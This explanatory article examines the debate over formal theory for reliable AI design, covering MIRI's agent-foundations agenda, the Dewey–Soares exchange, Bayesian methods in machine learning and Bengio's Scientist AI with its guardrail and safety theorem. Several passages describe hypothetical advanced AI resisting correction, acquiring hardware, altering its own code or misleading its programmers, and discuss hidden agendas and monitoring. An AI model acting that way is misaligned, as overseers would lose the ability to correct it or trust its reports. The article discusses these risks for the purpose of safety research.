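# How much formal theory is needed to design advanced AI systems reliably

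## What is the disagreement about?

Researchers who want advanced artificial intelligence to be safe disagree about how much formal theory its designers need. Formal theory here means definitions and axioms exact enough to prove consequences from. Some researchers think designers can build such a system reliably only once they have an exact account of how a reasoner should form beliefs and choose actions. Others think the kind of partial mathematical argument that already guides machine learning is enough, or rely more on testing systems and training them on human judgement.

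The main proponent of the view that reliable design requires a lot of formal theory is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers called their search for principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) count HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Much of the debate took place in technical reports, grant reviews and forum comments, and participants often struggled to say exactly what they disagreed about.

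### Three grades of guidance

An engineer can use trial and measurement to get a thermostat working that switches an electric heater on when a room falls below 20 °C and off when the room is warm enough. She installs it, logs the temperature for a week and finds that the heater switches on and off every minute, so she widens the gap between the two switching points and logs another week. She now has good evidence about how the thermostat works with that room and heater in that fortnight's weather, but if she tested it in October, she knows very little about how it will work on a January night.

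A principled justification is an argument from general theory that a method should work. It does not require a full description of the system that uses the method. For the thermostat, the theory is elementary physics. A room loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. If the loss is 80 watts per degree and the heater gives 2,000 watts, the heater can keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the room will drop below 20 °C whenever the outside temperature stays below −5 °C. The engineer could not have learned this from logs recorded in October. Similar reasoning applies to delay. If the room warms by a tenth of a degree a minute and the sensor lags five minutes behind, the temperature will overshoot by about half a degree, whatever the make of the sensor. The engineer still has to measure the 80 watts, and she cannot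 use the physics to predict a corroded contact or a window left open.

A complete axiomatic description is a much larger project. The term comes from Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), where it means a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning and that theorists choose because the axioms, or their consequences, are desirable in themselves. To treat the thermostat this way, a theorist would define every environment the device might face, what it could observe, and what makes one history of room temperatures better than another. She would then prove that one switching rule is best by that standard, and ideally that every other rule violates an axiom. The best rule might need more computation than any thermostat could do, because such theorists set efficiency aside at first.

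Nobody develops a formal theory to design a thermostat, because a bad one only leaves a room cold for a night, and so few things can happen to a room that some physics and a few weeks of logs will cover them. The case for developing such a theory for advanced AI rests on the claim that failures could do serious harm and that these systems will face too many situations for existing knowledge and testing to cover.

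### What “reliable” means

The HRAD debate concerns a kind of reliability that is harder to measure than the rates engineers usually use, such as failures per thousand hours of use under known conditions. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. They also expect that people could not undo some of the errors. Programmers correct today's software by shutting it down and editing the code. A system more capable than its makers might prevent this by acquiring new hardware, altering its own program or resisting the correction.

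Their example of an untested situation is an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce a circuit that oscillates. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer and amplified it. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) adds that the design did without the capacitors that human engineers rely on. It argues that testing candidates on a simulated board would never have exposed the problem, because the experimenters would have simulated only the features they thought relevant, and they would not have thought of radio reception.

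This was a small experiment with a crude search method, and the result was harmless and easy to notice. It is good evidence for the narrow point that a search process can exploit features that testers did not think to include in their tests. Any estimate of how much worse the problem becomes with more capable systems is an extrapolation.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers need a formal understanding of a system, because even extensive testing combined with a gut feeling that it will keep working is not enough. In their view, designers should be able to state precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and explain precisely why this particular system can solve it. The explanation has to wait until somebody has a practical design, but they argue that stating the problem is theoretical work that people can begin now.

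### MIRI’s agenda

The 2014 paper divides the task into three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, making one that tolerates its programmers' mistakes, and specifying goals worth pursuing. Soares and Fallenstein focused mainly on the first, HRAD, because it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on, and they listed four topics within it.

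- Realistic world-models. An agent that runs on a physical computer is part of the world it is trying to learn about, and existing ideal theories of learning place the learner outside. The agent also has to find the things its goal mentions, such as atoms of a certain kind, inside whatever model of the world it ends up with.
- Decision theory. To choose an action, an agent compares what would happen if it took each of the alternatives, but a deterministic program will in fact take only one. Theorists lack a satisfactory account of what “would happen” means for the others, above all when copies of the same program face the same choice.
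- Logical uncertainty. A reasoner can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A system that improves itself or builds a successor must judge whether to trust something more capable than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance.

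MIRI chose problems about idealised reasoners by asking what would remain unsolved if the task were much easier. Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter with one simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program. The example assumes ample computing speed, so some piece of understanding must be missing.

Chess illustrates the benefit that MIRI's researchers hoped to get from formal theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by building the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came 46 years after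 Shannon's paper. But trees and backward search are the concepts that let programmers think about chess heuristics at all. MIRI's researchers wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, and did not expect anyone to run the ideal algorithm.

Chess has exact rules and a finite board, though, and whether reasoning at large resembles it is a good part of what people dispute.

### Dewey’s case and Soares’s reply

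In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, was deciding whether to fund MIRI. As part of the evaluation it asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them its own technical advisers, to assess recent MIRI papers. It made a grant while stating strong reservations about the research. Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, explained the reservations the following year. He first tried to put the case for HRAD as well as he could, and arrived at four steps:

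1. Advanced AI systems will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions do not, at bottom, know what they are doing, and will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system misaligned, that is, working towards ends its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results.
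4. So designers without such a description will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and the right course is to understand the subject deeply, starting with that description.

This is a reconstruction that Dewey and a colleague wrote in their own words after many conversations with MIRI. He and others had spent more than a hundred hours on more detailed versions, but dropped them because they neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded him and his colleagues. The remaining argument is based on the value of fundamental understanding for dealing with unforeseen problems, and doesn't describe any particular accident. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, which has a good record of finding important truths that people could not have predicted.

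He agreed with much of this. He found the existing ideal theories unsatisfying as descriptions of how an AI system should reason, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's equation for an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. He also agreed about the impact of advanced AI, and that after some point nobody will be able to intervene in certain systems. His claim about mistakes was weaker than the one in step 3. He said that some plausible kinds would be catastrophic. And he agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they have some kind of description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it.

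That last concession shows where Dewey disagreed with MIRI, because "some kind of description" need not be a set of axioms. He doubted that the kind HRAD sought would fit the systems engineers were likely to build, partly because he knew of no complete axiomatic description that had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. In a heading in his essay, he gave a 25% credence, with a question mark, that HRAD will be applicable. After also considering that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, he thought it about 20% likely that a mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned systems when advanced AI first became possible, if they did relatively little other alignment research. He also thought it about 75% likely that other research looked more promising, especially training systems to reason as people do or would approve of, and that HRAD would add little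 if such work went reasonably well. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to funding.

These are one person's judgements, and Dewey warned that some of them would probably turn out to be miscalibrated. He also recognised that the lack of advocates is hard to interpret. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet professional philosophers had largely overlooked it, so neglect can come from social distance and unfamiliar writing. He did not think this explained the reaction of AI researchers, because the technical advisers he trusted most had discussed the work at length and remained unconvinced. Despite the 10% figure, he favoured funding enough HRAD to find out whether it mattered more than it seemed to, because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for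 that.

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, replied in the comments under Dewey's essay. He called the four steps a decent summary but rewrote the third. In his version, many mistakes that seem small can enter a design early and make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the programming language C with a zero byte, instead of storing the string's length in front of it. Because the length isn't stored, a programmer copying a string has to work out whether it will fit in the space available, and if she forgets, the copy can overwrite neighbouring memory. Decades later, this is still a major source of security holes.

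The comparison fits his claim about timing, because the choice looked minor, came early, and an enormous amount of software came to depend on it. It is weaker as an argument for formal theory. Anyone could have described both formats exactly at the time, but people didn't foresee the problems the choice would later cause.

Soares also thought that most flaws would not cause a catastrophe. He expected any large software system to contain many trivial flaws, and denied that the code of an advanced AI must be free of bugs or proven safe before it is worth running. Even a serious flaw, he thought, would most likely produce a system that does not work, or one so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. He thought a careful team's most likely failure was getting stuck, either because it could not build the system or because it could see that the system was misaligned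 but could not find a remedy in a reasonable time.

Soares gave less weight to unforeseen problems than Dewey had. He said that MIRI's researchers often had in mind kinds of failure they thought were easy to foresee, but that they did not match each research topic to a failure it would prevent. They worked on logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner will face it, and because they expected a broad understanding of how a system reasons to help against many failures at once. Dewey found this confusing and asked for examples. It sounded to him like the argument he had already described, which involved no concrete failure. Soares then named several kinds of failure, including a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers.

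Before Dewey answered, Soares had ended his first comment by explaining that by foundational understanding he meant “things like the usefulness of Bayesian justifications in modern ML”. Bayesian justifications are arguments from probability theory for why a learning method should work. Soares expected a good formal model of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He was unsure whether he and Dewey disagreed about the value of such arguments or had misunderstood each other.

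### Where they were talking past each other

Dewey and Soares were to some extent arguing about different things. In the thermostat example, Dewey doubted the theorist who wants to prove that one switching rule is best, while Soares defended the engineer who calculates heat loss. A person can consistently think that the calculation is invaluable and the proof is a waste of effort.

The two grades are connected, however, and MIRI’s position depends on that connection. The engineer can do her rough calculation because someone else stated the laws of heat exactly. Bayesian arguments in machine learning likewise draw on a theory with exact axioms, even though no working system carries out the ideal calculation. On this view, researchers look for exact theories so that later engineers can use them loosely. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, had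 already denied that MIRI was aiming for perfection, and said it was using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. In an email that Soares appended, his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people would one day adapt for a safe AI would have “very simple cores”, explainable in three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts of the mathematics would not carry over.

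Soares and the reviewers would still have disagreed after clearing up the misunderstanding. In the same comments, Soares called a solid understanding of how a system does its abstract reasoning "fairly indispensable" to adequate safety guarantees for AI more capable than people. This is a much stronger claim than saying that Bayesian arguments are useful. He did not think he and the reviewers disagreed about how likely people were, by default, to have such an understanding of early smarter-than-human systems. He guessed that they disagreed about how hard alignment would be without it, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first.

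By 2026 Soares was MIRI's president and had stopped looking for the answer in technical research. *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, presents his 2025 book with Yudkowsky as marking that change. He now argues for an international agreement to monitor advanced chips. He likened the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but does not make the potion of immortality work. His change of course is relevant to whether anyone will have the understanding in time, but it is not evidence that designers can do without it.

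Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, went back over the public debate and found it “not even clear what the disagreement is about”. He reduced the case for making HRAD the top priority to a compound claim. More direct work on the safety of machine-learning systems must be unpromising, and at least one of the following must also be true:

- even an imprecise theory of rationality, closer to economics than to physics, would help people align advanced AI;
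- people can find a precise theory, and having it would help;
- people can find a theory precise enough to predict how any agent they are handed will behave.

Readers need not decide whether rationality has an exact theory if they expect learning from people to succeed, as Dewey mostly did, or if they doubt it will but think even an imprecise theory would help. Everyone else faces harder questions. What does an engineer gain from a partial justification, and where does it fail? Does an exact theory of intelligence exist, and would its conclusions still hold under the approximations needed to build a real machine? Has anyone used such a theory to design a working system? How much can engineers rely on testing and human feedback in untested situations, when some mistakes are permanent?

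## What does a Bayesian justification give an engineer?

Soares's example of useful foundational understanding was the Bayesian argument for a learning method. Such arguments begin with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities when data arrive. The prior, P(H), is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the data D. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability of those data if H is true. The posterior, P(H | D), is the probability of H after taking the data into account, and it follows from the other two:

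P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and gets heads. A two-headed coin always gives heads and a fair coin gives it half the time, so the probability that this coin has two heads rises from 1/2 to (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. To predict the next toss, they average the two hypotheses' predictions using the new weights, which gives a probability of heads of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive probability.

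### Why people take it to be the right rule

Bayes' theorem follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability, but the advice that a reasoner should hold beliefs as probabilities and use the theorem to revise them needs a defence.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used an argument about betting to defend the first half of the advice, that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain should regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If she also believes to degree 0.6 that it will stay dry, she will pay £1.20 for two tickets, only one of which will pay out, and lose 20p whatever the weather. A bookmaker can construct such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, against anyone whose degrees of belief break the axioms. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument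 to changes of belief. If someone has a fixed plan for revising her beliefs that departs from Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows the plan can sell her some bets before an observation and others after it so that she loses overall whatever she observes. These arguments assume that she will buy or sell any bet at her stated price, that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of its parts, and that she can list in advance everything she might observe.

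In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox gave a justification that does not involve betting. He assumed that a reasoner measures the plausibility of each statement with a single real number, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. He argued that, under some smoothness and consistency conditions, these numbers must obey the rules of probability after a change of scale. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample with finitely many statements, so the theorem needs a further assumption. Some critics also reject the assumption that a single number is enough, because they doubt that it can distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence.

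Both arguments assume a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of her beliefs. MIRI's researchers hoped to remove this idealisation with a theory of logical uncertainty. The reasoner is also free to choose her hypotheses and prior, so a person who starts out certain that all coins are fair can follow the rule perfectly and never learn that one is biased. The arguments therefore give an engineer a reason to write her assumptions down as probabilities and accept what follows from them.

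### From a prior to a penalty

Weight decay is a standard machine learning technique with a short Bayesian derivation. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program changes to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. If there are many weights and few examples, the program can fit accidental patterns in the data that will not recur. Weight decay discourages this by adding to the error a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

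The derivation is exact for a linear model, which predicts y by multiplying each input in x by a weight and adding up the results, written w·x. It takes two assumptions:

- Each observed y equals the true w·x plus noise from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ².
- Before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance τ².

The height of a Gaussian curve at a distance d from its centre is proportional to exp(−d² / 2v), where v is the variance. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

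exp(−Σ(y − w·x)² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²)

Σ means a sum over the observations, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. P(D) is missing because it is the same for every choice of weights. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable weights are those that minimise

Σ(y − w·x)² / 2σ² + ‖w‖² / 2τ²

The first term is the usual squared error divided by twice the noise variance. The second term, minus the logarithm of the prior, is the weight-decay penalty. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the squared error plus λ‖w‖², where λ = σ²/τ².

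Take a single observation, x = 1 and y = 3, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 4. Without a prior, the best weight w is 3, because it fits the observation exactly. With the prior, the quantity to minimise is (3 − w)²/2 + w²/8. Its slope is zero when 3 − w = w/4, which gives w = 2.4. There the error term is 0.18 and the prior's penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.90, whereas w = 3 gives no error but a penalty of 1.125.

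A designer can use λ = σ²/τ² to work out when to penalise weights and how heavily. The penalty should be stronger when the data are noisier and weaker when the range of plausible weights is wider. The penalty matters most when data are scarce. With ten observations at x = 1 averaging 3, the estimate rises to 30/10.25, or about 2.93, because the error term has grown tenfold while the penalty has stayed the same. Many training programs minimise the average error per example instead of the sum, and in those λ should be divided by the number of examples. If the designer re-records a length in centimetres instead of metres, its weight should shrink by a factor of a hundred, so one penalty for all the inputs makes sense only once they are on a common scale. If she believes that most weights are exactly or nearly zero and a few are large, she can replace the Gaussian with a sharply peaked prior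 and derive a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight.

She still has to supply σ² and τ², much as the heating engineer had to measure her 80 watts per degree. The derivation doesn't help her choose the number of layers or the training algorithm, and the algorithm can affect whether adding the penalty to the error works best. With the simplest algorithm, which moves every weight a small step downhill, adding the penalty has the same effect as shrinking each weight by a fixed fraction at every step, which is why the method is called "weight decay". Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2019) that the two procedures differ under Adam, a popular algorithm that rescales the step for each weight separately. They found that shrinking the weights directly worked better, although the derivation supports adding the penalty to the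 error.

The prior may also poorly express what the designer believes. Many networks normalise the output of each layer, so doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the predictions unchanged. In these networks, preferring small weights does not favour any kind of prediction, and weight decay acts mainly by changing the size of each training step relative to the weights. Engineers still use it because it works in tests.

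### When every hypothesis is false

The coin calculation relied on the bag containing only fair and two-headed coins. Suppose the coin is actually bent and lands heads three times in four. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, and from then on the reasoner is certain that the coin is fair and predicts heads half the time, however many tosses she sees. This is misspecification, where none of the learner's hypotheses is true. It is usual in engineering, since real noise is never exactly Gaussian.

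Statisticians have often taken comfort in the idea that the posterior will at least settle on the hypothesis nearest the truth, as it did with the coin. "Nearest" means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the true probabilities would. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed that the posterior can fail to settle on that hypothesis even in a simple line-fitting problem.

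They generated data for which the right answer was the flat line y = 0. For each point, the program tossed a simulated coin. On heads, it picked x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, it placed the point at exactly x = 0, y = 0. They then fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, using standard priors. All of these models assumed equal noise at every x, which was false because half the points had none. The flat line was among the candidates, had substantial prior probability, and was the best of them by both Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared error. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved towards more and more complicated models, and the predictions were bad. When they removed the points at the origin, making the noise assumption correct, ordinary Bayesian fitting worked very well.

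The points at the origin lie exactly on the right line, but averaging over curves makes them a problem. Curves that all pass close to the origin but disagree elsewhere average to a forecast that is confident at the origin and vague away from it. This forecast matches the true, uneven noise more closely than any single curve can. Bayes' rule favours good probability forecasts, and by that standard the average beat the flat line. But it did badly at the task Grünwald and van Ommen had set, which was to guess y with a small squared error.

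The same failure appeared in Bayesian ridge regression, the linear model with a Gaussian prior from the weight-decay derivation. The posterior eventually recovered, but only with vastly more data than a correct model would have needed. The remedy was to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as a fraction of one. The method chose η from the data, and in the polynomial example it chose about 0.4. For the single observation above, that value would lower the estimate from 2.4 to about 1.85. In ridge regression, 1/η acts as the penalty's strength, so the remedy penalises more heavily than the Bayesian calculation would. Setting the strength by Bayesian methods penalised far too little. When the noise variance was fixed in advance, the remedy came close to cross-validation, an old procedure in which the engineer holds back part of the data and keeps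 the setting that predicts it best.

All of these results come from simulations in which half the data were deliberately placed at one point. Grünwald and van Ommen wrote that further study was needed to find out whether anything similar happens with real data. But an engineer whose models are all wrong can no longer assume that Bayesian fitting will find the best of them, even when the best one is simple and she considered it plausible from the start.

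### Cold posteriors

Florian Wenzel and colleagues, in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), drew many sets of weights from the approximate posterior of image and text classifiers and averaged the resulting predictions, as Bayesian theory recommends. The averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. They improved when the team raised the posterior to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. In the example with one weight, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on 2.4 with variance 0.8. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 leaves the centre unchanged and reduces the variance to 0.08, which is equivalent to counting both the data and the prior ten times. Grünwald and van Ommen, by contrast, had to count each observation less than once. An engineer who knows only that her model is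 wrong therefore can't tell whether to give the data more weight or less.

Researchers have since proposed several explanations. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. When they drew weights from the usual Gaussian prior, the resulting network typically put nearly every image in the same class, which nobody would expect of a useful classifier. Laurence Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the effect to the likelihood. The people who compile standard image collections keep pictures whose labels are clear, so each label is more reliable than the model assumes. A likelihood that accounts for this gives a result that looks like a cold posterior. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used hundreds of specialised processors to sample the posterior much more accurately.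 They found no need for cooling and traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures.

Each of these explanations blames the assumptions rather than Bayes' theorem, which is a fair defence of the theorem. But researchers noticed the faulty assumptions because experiments had shown that the predictions were poor.

Izmailov's team also found that the accurately sampled networks did badly on images corrupted by noise, often worse than ordinary ones. Their second paper that year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explains why. In a set of handwritten digits, the pixels in the corners are always black. The weights attached to those pixels never affect a prediction during training, so the data provide no information about them, and they stay as scattered under the posterior as under the prior. A noisy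 test image lights up the corner pixels, and the scattered weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the same weights to zero, where they do no harm. This matters to a designer worried about situations she has not tested, because careful Bayesian averaging falls back on the prior where the data run out, and is only as good there as a prior she may have chosen for convenience.

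### Training a network on its own prior

Engineers can avoid choosing a prior over weights by choosing one over whole data sets, since people have a better idea of what data look like. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues did this with TabPFN, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Nature, 2025). TabPFN predicts missing values in one column of a table from the other columns, which might hold measurements of a hospital's patients.

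The designers wrote a program that invents tables. It draws a random network of causes and effects, favoring simpler ones, passes random numbers through it, and records some of the results as columns. The program then hides part of one column, and a neural network tries to fill in the missing entries from the rest of the table. Training repeats this on the order of a hundred million times, using only invented data. A user can then supply a real table with some values missing from one column, and the network predicts them without further training.

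The coins show why this approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose the program generated pairs of tosses by drawing coins from the bag. Among the pairs that begin with heads, the second toss is heads five times in six. If the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, then giving heads a probability of 5/6 produces the lowest average penalty. That is the posterior predictive probability, and the network can learn it without anyone programming Bayes' theorem. The same reasoning applies to tables of any complexity, provided the network is flexible enough and trains for long enough.

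Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on standard benchmarks with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Here the Bayesian argument determined much more than the strength of a penalty. It determined what the network trained on and how to score its answers, and it made the design problem one of describing plausible tables. The argument applies to real tables only so far as they resemble the invented ones, and the evidence that they do comes from the benchmarks.

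### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build a general-purpose AI system on a Bayesian justification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the gravest dangers of advanced AI to agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. It proposes a two-part system called Scientist AI, which would only explain and predict.

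The first is a world model, which generates theories to explain the data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, about what causes what. The world model should generate each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the data. Following an idea from Ray Solomonoff, the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

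The second part is an inference machine, a neural network that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a probability. Ideally it would average the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors, but that takes too much computation even for small questions. For example, it may be easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause. So the network would learn to approximate the answer, largely from examples the world model generated. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and programs became better than people by practising on games generated from the rules.

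Bengio and colleagues expect two benefits for safety. The first is that a Bayesian system would be more cautious. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and a 1% chance under the other. Ordinary training may settle on either theory. A Bayesian system would average the two and report about a 45% chance of harm, and a guardrail, a program that checks another system's actions before allowing them, could block the action. The second benefit is that more computing power should bring the network closer to the correct posterior probability, which is the single best solution to the training objective. At that optimum, the system cannot choose between answers in order to manipulate anyone. By contrast, they regard current language models as more prone to deception as training computation grows.

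The 2025 paper describes several things that could go wrong. Researchers had tested the training methods only on narrow scientific problems with short theories, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. The system can score the theories it tries but can't see where better ones are, so it could miss the best one, though it could start from every theory that human scientists have proposed. A question that assumes something impossible has no correct probability, so the system could give any answer. A theory might also fit the data while containing a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would need extra bits, which lower the theory's prior probability, and would take computation away from prediction. They also ask for more research on this threat. Their reply works best against an agenda added to an existing theory, because the theory without it is then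 certain to be shorter.

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system, published a more formal case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It adds two requirements for training. First, a program would relabel most text as a record of someone making a claim. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is flat", which is true. The system must separately estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. This should teach the system to explain what people write without imitating it. Second, training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The system may predict what will happen if it publishes an answer, but the training program may not favour versions of the system whose answers bring about particular results.

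The central theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose probability of causing some specified serious harm, even with a guardrail in place, is above a chosen threshold. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that fraction. Then

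probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

As a hypothetical example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training (R) and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand (C), the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The inequality is little more than arithmetic, so the safety case depends on R and C really being small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated, mutually consistent false assurances, which random weights would almost never produce. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are plausible, but neither has been proved for an actual network.

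Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a capable enough network could develop its own goals in its weights, whatever the training objective rewards. They argue that such a network would have to keep making coordinated errors, which should make it less accurate. They concede that some of its beliefs might never be expressed in words, and say that further work is needed to show how well the theorem's conditions hold in a concrete design.

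Misspecification is a problem here too, because the 2026 paper requires that at least one of the theories the system can express is correct. It defends this assumption by allowing theories of any length, including any computer program, so every known scientific model is among them. This is a reasonable answer to the bent coin, whose true behaviour was not on the list. It helps less with a finite network, which can give weight only to theories it finds and evaluates. The argument that the predictions will be accurate assumes that they converge to the posterior as training continues. The posterior itself may also fail to recognise a danger because the data contain too little information about it. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether it will recognise one, and they leave out harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Their work therefore gives weaker assurance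 about a system that is mistaken than about one that deceives people.

Most of the engineering remains to be done. The paper gives requirements for the program that relabels the data, but no finished algorithm. No one has yet tested its claim that the system could match the predictive power of today's language models. The plan is to train the system from scratch, because a network that has already learned to imitate people might have picked up their drives. The 2025 paper proposed adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, with weaker assurances.

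In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio says he is now very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, though he acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a more limited role, as one component that estimates risk within a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring account of the project, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that monitors other companies' systems.

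In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says a guardrail of this kind must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped that demonstrating the method would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

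## What would an exact specification of general intelligence look like?

AIXI, an equation Marcus Hutter published in 2000, is the fullest attempt so far to specify general intelligence exactly. It describes an agent that acts using the kind of prior Solomonoff developed. Bengio's Scientist AI uses the same kind of prior but, for safety, does not act.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins by asking what a programmer could do with unlimited computing power. She could write a program that plays chess perfectly, because the rules define winning, but not one that drives a car or survives in the wild, because nobody has specified those problems exactly. Hutter offered AIXI as a candidate for the missing specification.

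### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence, such as a string of zeros and ones. Its hypotheses are computer programs that print sequences. To compare the programs' lengths, a theorist first picks a universal machine, a computer that can run any other computer's programs once they are translated into its language. Each program in that language is a string of bits, and a program of length ℓ gets the prior weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Theorists use languages in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1.

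In the simplest version, a program either prints the data seen so far or it doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. Applying Bayes' theorem then amounts to eliminating the programs that don't match the data. The remaining programs predict the next symbol, with each program's prediction counted in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit the data. One is 3 bits long and prints 01 repeatedly. The other is 5 bits long and prints 010101 and then only ones. Their prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32, so their posterior probabilities are (1/8)/(5/32) = 0.8 and (1/32)/(5/32) = 0.2. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 0.8. If it is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has probability 1.

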